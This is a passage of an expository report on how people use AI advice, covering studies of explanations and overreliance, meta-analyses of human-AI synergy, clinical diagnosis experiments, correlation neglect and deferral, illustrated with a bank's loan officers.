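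Half of the people who saw a written explanation also saw the separate verdicts, as did half of those who saw no explanation. Taking both halves together, people followed right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the study could have missed a modest change in how often people overrode them. Overall, decisions were about three points more accurate with explanations.

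More worryingly, when the verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing both made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8% without the verdicts, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the AI was by design equally accurate in both situations. In a real system, agreement might be a sign that the advice is right, but a lender would have to measure how reliable a sign it is before encouraging its officers to rely on it, especially if both verdicts come from the same model and can share its mistakes.

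### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies crediting explanations with better decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. This casts doubt on whether the explanations themselves helped, because almost anything that made people agree with the AI more would have raised their scores. In one study, people sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

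Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and its confidence before answering. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions. Accuracy on beer reviews was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

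On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages hid these opposite effects. Poor explanations don't seem to have been the problem, since highlights chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by software.

Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly by themselves, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. They may have noticed a few obvious errors and become wary of the AI. A loan officer rarely gets such quick feedback, and most of her system's errors won't be obvious.

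Another display in the study gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their decisions didn't become significantly more accurate.

Explanations written by a language model might be more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected participants' accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't change significantly. This fits an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant benefit from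 explanations.

People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they read none. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, and people took longer to answer after reading it. They may have found the exaggerated language off-putting. The neutral style is the bigger concern for a lender, because a bank's system would normally use it.

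### Doctors and wrong advice

One might expect doctors to catch more errors than volunteers who judge beer reviews for a few dollars, because doctors have far more training and far more at stake.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray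 areas that had influenced the model.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points (after rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

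The age-biased model's heatmaps gave clinicians a visible clue that something was wrong. They highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To use the clue, they had to know what a heatmap represents, notice that this one mostly highlighted bone, and conclude they should disregard the advice. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

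Heatmaps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Adding the saliency map did not significantly improve on the prediction alone.

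Written reasoning might suit doctors better than coloured patches. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given the plain diagnosis.

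Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures don't support this when the reasoning is compared with a plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 30.6% of the time when they saw a plain diagnosis whose brief explanation was also wrong. GPT-4 was more accurate when it gave its reasoning (80%) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). The researchers still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting for this difference in a statistical model. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They object that this also removes cases in which the AI's help made a larger difference.

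The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its first entry was wrong. Radiologists then gave that entry as their own diagnosis in 63.3% of judgements if its explanation was correct and in 80.0% if it wasn't. Doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to keep an open mind, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage them from thinking of a sixth. The comparison is limited because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. The step-by-step version was wrong on only four cases, and the list may have been wrong on cases that were also harder for the radiologists.

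### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In most of these experiments, using an explanation to check an answer took about as much work as finding the answer. Someone who reads an argument for option C on a law school question still has to work through the question to know whether the argument holds. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was why explanations had failed. They see overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In simple terms, checking is worthwhile when

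p × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. A good explanation lowers c.

Researchers gave people mazes and asked them which of four exits was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

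In small mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, presumably because solving the maze was almost as easy as checking the path. The researchers had predicted a difference in medium mazes but found no clear one. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving is slow but following the path is quick, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

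The format of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it themselves, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted line. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

In a fourth experiment, participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. A fifth experiment measured the monetary value people put on the explanations. It was higher when the explanations were easier to read and when the mazes were harder.

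The same reasoning suggests that people will check less as AI improves. Suppose a bank loses £500 in profit each time it wrongly refuses an applicant. If one refusal in ten is wrong, a check that always finds the error is worth up to £50 of an officer's time, but if one in a hundred is wrong, it is worth only up to £5. The officer may have less reason to check than the bank does, because the lost profit isn't hers. The bank's calculation also leaves out the applicant's loss.

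### Competence, effort or anchoring

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account has two main alternatives. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or they may anchor on whichever answer comes first and adjust too little.

The experiment with bonuses is the strongest evidence that effort matters. The same people saw the same kind of display at both rates of pay, so the look of the explanation can't be why their behaviour changed. The results for the written directions are also evidence against the idea that any explanation creates trust. The directions looked thorough, but people who saw them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. However, this comparison was unplanned, and the researchers had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and giving no feedback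 after the training phase.

Effort doesn't explain the used-car results so well. The separate verdicts didn't help anyone check a price, and they affected decisions only when they agreed. It seems more likely that people took agreement as a sign of competence, though it may also have given them an excuse to stop looking. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations with no useful content increased trust.

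An experiment could separate these accounts by keeping the advice the same and scrambling only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes such a test. Clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the factors' contributions. If people follow advice as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, they are not responding to the explanation's content.

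In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, people saw the AI's answer and highlights before they had formed a view, so they may have anchored on the AI's answer. People who give their own answer first may anchor on that instead. When one of the AI agents in the trivia tournaments agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but an AI's agreement also gives a team some reason to feel more confident. The researchers only observed what teams did, so their results can't show how much of the figure is due to bias.

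Spitzer and colleagues cite more direct evidence from research on diagnostic software, in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but did little if they came later. Asking people for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A study that does so could underestimate how much a risk score influences an officer who sees it as soon as she opens the file. Interfaces that make people think before they see the advice rely on the same effect.

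All three mechanisms probably play a part. Effort has the best experimental support, because researchers directly changed the effort required and the rewards, and behaviour changed as predicted. However, those experiments used maze tasks.

### Checking the answer or describing the model

The highlighted path and the heatmap were both easy-to-read explanations. The path helped people reject wrong answers because it was evidence about the maze. Someone who follows it to an exit without meeting a wall knows that the exit is right. The path doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer to be useful. It would work just as well if a program had copied the exits from an answer key and drawn the lines afterwards.

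The heatmap was evidence about the model, so even a perfectly faithful one could leave the clinician not knowing whether the patient had pneumonia. A map centred on the bones shows that the model had a poor basis for its answer, but the answer could still be right by luck, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. At most, the clinician can set the advice aside and diagnose the patient without the help the AI was supposed to provide.

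Mishra and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer, and an experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors. Descriptions of how a model works are more useful to the people who build and audit it, who have time to investigate why it rates asthma patients as low risk, for example, and can change it.

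Most feature attributions for a loan decision describe the model. A loan officer who reads that a low battery level raised an applicant's estimated risk by 12 points learns nothing new about whether the applicant will repay. She could check the system's reasons in a minute if it instead listed three missed payments and linked to the bank statements.

An explanation can make the facts behind a forecast easier to check, but a loan officer still has to judge what they imply. Someone checking a path through a maze can confirm that it works by seeing that it reaches the exit, but an officer who confirms three missed payments still doesn't know whether the applicant will default. The explanation may also omit facts in the applicant's favour, such as a new job, and an officer who checks only what the system cites won't find them.

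People are also not very good at recognising which explanations to trust. Gor and colleagues looked at 57 features of the AI agents' explanations in the trivia tournaments. The features that best predicted a right answer included whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, as rated by a language model. The players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. The only feature in the top six for both was whether the explanation relied on specific clues in the question. Explanations that cited such clues also made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

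The players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed on the hardest questions, teams picked the right agent 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. They could learn quickly because trivia questions have known answers. A bank could give its officers similar practice on old loans with known outcomes, mixing in some wrong recommendations and telling the officers after each file whether the borrower repaid.

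## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

With practice, a loan officer may get better at using the network's advice. Her decisions may then be more accurate than they were without it, but still less accurate than the network's own. In that case the bank would make fewer mistakes by automating the decision, so a study can show that AI helps people without showing that the people are needed.

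### Two baselines

One experiment tested people on several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, contrast two of the tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
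| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people with both tasks. On the hotel reviews, however, they would have done even better by accepting every answer it gave. Only the bird task showed synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. This is narrower than augmentation in general, which need not improve anything. Comparing the pair with the person alone is useful when the law or safety rules out full automation. For example, a hospital that must have a doctor sign each diagnosis needs to know whether the AI improves the doctor's work. A bank that is free to automate also needs to know whether the pair does better than the AI alone.

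### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pairs − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, a person and an AI together did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people on their own. But pairs did worse on average than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

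The second comparison is slightly harsh when the partners are close, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours the one that got lucky. That can't explain the large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment | g against the better partner |
|---|---|
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

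The figure for creating content comes from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, though the figure is significantly higher than the one for choices. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that writing or drawing combines an inspired part, which people do well, with a routine part that AI can fill in. Approving or refusing a loan is a choice between set options, so it belongs to the group of tasks where combining a person and an AI looks less promising.

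To explain the last two rows, they suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, but it is a hypothesis, since the pooled studies didn't measure that skill separately. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The results also varied enormously, and almost none of the variation was sampling error, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular bank.

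### Later evidence

The studies in this analysis predate most experiments with current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss was no longer detectable among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect improvement.

A larger synthesis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found no improvement. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures, and an agent from a different developer's model family checked samples of the work. The analysis covers only generative AI, and by October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. The analysis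 also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably well behind today's.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measured how the AI did by itself. A bank can't use the other 397 to learn whether its officers improve on the AI's decisions. Researchers may also be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make the average loss look larger than it is.

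Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one found larger gains over the person alone when the AI explained its answers. But the AI usually made better decisions than the person, as in the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues questioned, so the larger gains may have come from people agreeing with it more often.

Medical studies are similarly mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial in which the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians who used language models and found that clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone. In simulated consultations, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no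 significant difference between assisted doctors and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the study could have missed a large difference in either direction.

A formula can sometimes combine human and AI judgments well when a person can't. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a statistical rule combined the separate diagnoses of doctors and language models, and the result was more accurate than either group's diagnoses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and models making different mistakes. So the information needed to do better than either alone can be available even when a person who sees the AI's advice fails to use it.

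A person and an AI together don't always do better than either alone, though. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in forecasting the success of new ventures, in which the best human forecaster combined with the best model did no better than the model alone.

### The eight patterns of right and wrong

Whether a person and an AI together can do better than either alone depends on what happens when they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the exact conditions for a yes-or-no question. The person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Three digits represent each pattern, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order person, AI, final answer. For example, 101 means the person was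 right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept their first answer.

The final answer is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111. The AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the AI's total from the final answer's removes the patterns they share. The same subtraction works for the person's first answer. If each pattern stands for its share of all cases,

final accuracy − AI's accuracy = (101 + 001) − (010 + 110)

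final accuracy − person's accuracy = (011 + 001) − (100 + 110)

Patterns 001 and 110 are odd, because in both of them the person drops an answer that the AI agrees with. If nobody does that, both are zero and two conditions remain:

- The pair beats the AI if 101 is more common than 010. When the person overrules the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. This is human correction.
- The pair beats the person if 011 is more common than 100. When the person switches to the AI's answer, it must be right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this algorithmic correction.

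Synergy requires the pair to be more accurate than both the person and the AI alone. If the AI is the more accurate partner, it is enough for the person to correct the AI's errors, since a pair that beats the AI also beats the person. A bank whose network is more accurate than its officers therefore only needs to count how often the network was wrong when an officer overruled it. Meehl wanted the same count for experts who claim to have spotted a "broken leg".

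The bank can fill in this record only for applicants whom an officer approved against the network's advice, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

These conditions are a matter of arithmetic, so they hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions. They specify what has to happen but not how to bring it about. They do show why a good track record isn't enough, since an officer can't tell from it which disagreements she should win.

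### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table gives the counts for radiologists reading knee MRI scans and endoscopists judging video clips of bowel growths.

| Pattern | First answer | AI | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
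| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

The radiologists overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so their corrections introduced more errors than they removed. Including the odd patterns, their final answers were correct in (238 + 11) − (202 + 1) = 46 fewer cases than the AI's, out of 1,548. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, the radiologists with the AI 77%, and the radiologists alone 76%. The AI helped the radiologists a little, but they would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answer.

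The endoscopists' final answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI. They overruled the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. When they switched to its answer, they corrected a mistake 827 times and introduced one 540 times.

Part of that gain may have come from looking twice. The endoscopists changed 418 answers that had matched the AI's, and 245 of those changes were corrections. The AI's advice is very unlikely to have prompted these changes. None of these comparisons includes a group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so they can't show how much a second look alone helps.

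Four of the seven studies showed no synergy, and human correction failed in all four. Algorithmic correction held in every study.

### Did a strong AI suppress correction?

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures. Campagner and colleagues see a "dominance trap" here, in which a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. Their own counts can show whether clinicians often gave up right answers when the AI was wrong, which would suggest they deferred too much, or often kept wrong answers when it was right, which would suggest they were too stubborn.

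| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
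| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

The radiologists seem to have been too reluctant to change their minds. In 284 of the MRI cases, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, and the radiologists kept their first view in 238 of them. They gave in to wrong advice from the AI in only 21 of 223 cases. If they had accepted the AI's answer in 47 of those 238 cases and changed nothing else, the pair would have beaten the AI. The other three failures look similar. The colorectal endoscopists gave in to wrong advice most often, and their pair did show synergy.

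A strong AI makes synergy harder, but it can do so without changing anyone's behaviour. Imagine 100 disagreements in which the clinician, unable to tell who is right, keeps her own answer 80 times. If the AI is right in 70 of the 100, she overrules it wrongly 56 times and correctly 24 times, and the pair gets 32 fewer cases right than the AI would alone. If she is right in 70 of them, her 20 switches bring six corrections and 14 new mistakes, so the pair gets only eight fewer right than she would alone. Favouring her own answer does much less harm when she is the better judge, which may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly where the AI was stronger.

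The ulcerative colitis study shows that a person and an AI can achieve synergy even when the person uses the AI's advice badly. Clinicians kept two thirds of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected, yet with the AI they scored about 1.5 points higher than they did alone. The clinicians were good enough to begin with that the missed corrections didn't cancel the gain.

The seven studies don't rule out a dominance trap in ordinary work. They all asked for the clinician's own answer first, which probably made people hold on to it, and none followed anyone for months to see whether they stopped looking carefully. But they do cast doubt on one remedy that Campagner and colleagues suggest, having people commit to a judgement before they see the advice, because the clinicians in the four failed studies had already done that.

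A review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they considered one after the other. A bank worried that its officers approve whatever the network recommends has reason to ask for their view before showing them the recommendation, but this could make matters worse if the officers ignore good advice.

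The kind of AI may also matter. In the five studies that used simulated systems, clinicians kept between 59% and 84% of their correctable mistakes. In the two that used real systems, for colorectal endoscopy and spinal X-rays, they kept about a fifth. Perhaps they found the real advice more convincing, but two studies are too few to tell, and the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

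### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong when they and the AI agree. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is

(0.001 × 0.7) / (0.001 × 0.7 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 6.5%

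If the doctor and the AI both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises from 6.5% to 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same scan in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes that flag for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83.1% and may start a treatment that the patient almost certainly doesn't need.

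Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It doesn't show up in Campagner and colleagues' counts, because it makes people too sure of their answer without changing the answer. The used-car buyers who trusted an AI more when two of its verdicts agreed may have made the same mistake.

Amin and colleagues calculate what the mistake costs when someone estimates a quantity, such as how much an applicant can afford to repay each month. They measure the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what anyone knows in advance, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. For someone who treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own,

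average squared error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would make if the AI's information were all new. The second is the extra error from overlap. The table shows the errors when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.7. The last column shows the error for someone who allows for the overlap perfectly.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal combination |
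|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

A person who double-counts does worse with a weak AI's advice than alone, even though the AI's estimate contains some new information. If the AI is as good as she is, the two together do better than either alone. If it is somewhat better, the bank should use the AI alone. When the overlap is below 0.5, the person always does better with advice than without it. With these values of τ₀ and τ_H, the pair is never the best choice when the overlap is above 0.75.

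The overlap is probably the most useful idea in the model for a bank. It is high when an officer has only the file the network used, and lower when she has also met the applicant.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The last column shows that someone who combined the estimates perfectly would always be worth keeping, so the conclusion depends heavily on how well people combine them. It also assumes that the AI can keep gaining information. If the AI never receives much of the relevant information, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, it may never become precise enough for automation to be the better choice.

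The model is theoretical and has no data of its own. The best evidence for its main assumption comes from a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own. They also gave it too little weight. The model leaves out this second mistake, which looks more like what happened with the knee scans.

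### Time to learn

Someone who has used an AI system for a year should know its weak points better than someone who started half an hour ago, but almost all the evidence so far concerns new users. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to only some participants.

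Comparing results with and without feedback gives some support to the idea that learning matters:

| Studies | g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may not help people until they have learned how often a convincing one is wrong. However, the bottom row includes only 24 results, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors in the original analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they say only experiments can settle the question.

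What people learn also matters. In three studies with detailed records, participants came to follow a better AI more often when there were useful signs of its quality, which brings the pair closer to the AI's accuracy. To exceed that accuracy, people have to learn which of the AI's answers to reject. Loan officers would find this hard to learn on the job because they find out late, if at all, whether they were right.

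People may also do better when they can question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, alone and then in conversation with a language model. People scored 55.5% alone, GPT-4o scored 71%, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

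People improved even on questions that the model got wrong by itself. But when Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where the AI gave its answer and people couldn't reply, people with AI advice did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

Conversation is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two sets of experiments also used different tasks and different AI. Gains on questions the model got wrong alone don't prove that the person supplied the missing knowledge, because a model that fails on one prompt may succeed when someone rephrases the question or asks it to check its work. An automatic second prompt might produce the same gains.

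Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. The two skills correlated at about 0.64 in the group whose solo ability they could measure best. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the model had benefited more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. The bank's best judge of borrowers may therefore not be the best person to work with the network.

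### More than accuracy

Even a reliable measure of synergy would leave out things that a bank or hospital cares about. Accuracy, for example, counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 mistakes (10 missed tumours and 40 false alarms), while a doctor using the AI makes 60 (4 missed tumours and 56 false alarms). The AI alone is more accurate. But if missing a tumour does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the AI's mistakes do as much harm as 240 false alarms (40 + 10 × 20), and the pair's do as much as 136 (56 + 4 × 20).

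Vaccaro and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep a person in the process even if the AI is cheaper and better on average. It applies only if the person catches the rare, serious errors. To check this, a hospital would have to count those errors separately, and because they are rare, it would need many cases.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds several objections to treating synergy as the goal. Synergy is a relative measure, so partners who are right 40% and 42% of the time alone achieve it if they are right 45% of the time together, though such a pair should not be trusted with important decisions. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group. If an officer and a network make 18 fewer mistakes among 900 salaried applicants but eight more among 100 self-employed ones, total mistakes fall while the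 self-employed get worse decisions than before.

Synergy also takes time, training and attention. The 1.5 points gained in the ulcerative colitis study might justify a few extra seconds per case, but not doubling a specialist's time on each one. Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report the size of the gain together with what it required.

No one can observe synergy while a decision is being made, because measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore treat a history of synergy as one piece of evidence that a procedure is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the procedure still works after the AI has been updated. A refused applicant could reasonably ask for this evidence, and the bank would have to collect it again each time it retrained the network.

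## Ways to divide a decision between a person and an AI

In most experiments so far, a person judged every case with the AI's advice available. A bank could instead let the network decide some files on its own, give officers only parts of a file, or change what officers see before they decide.

### Passing difficult cases to a person

In deferral, the system decides the cases it handles well and passes the others to a person. Early versions used only the AI's confidence to choose which cases to pass on. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the system should also consider the person's weaknesses, an approach they called learning to defer. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these cases, the model should decide them despite its uncertainty.

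The system should pass a case on when

AI's expected error > person's expected error + cost of review

Each error is a probability of being wrong, and the cost is expressed as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a bank's network is right on 96% of the 800 files where its confidence is high and 66% of the 200 where its confidence is low. The bank sends those 200 to its officers.

| Files | Correct if the AI decides all | Correct if officers are 80% right on the unsure files | Correct if officers are 60% right on the unsure files |
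|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| 200 unsure | 132 | 160 | 120 |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 928 (92.8%) | 888 (88.8%) |

The officers need to be right on more than 66% of the files they get, even if they are less accurate than the network overall. The bank can't assume this, because files that are hard for a network may also be hard for people. Officers who are right on 80% of these files cut the error rate from 34% to 20%, so a review is worth up to 14% of the cost of a wrong decision.

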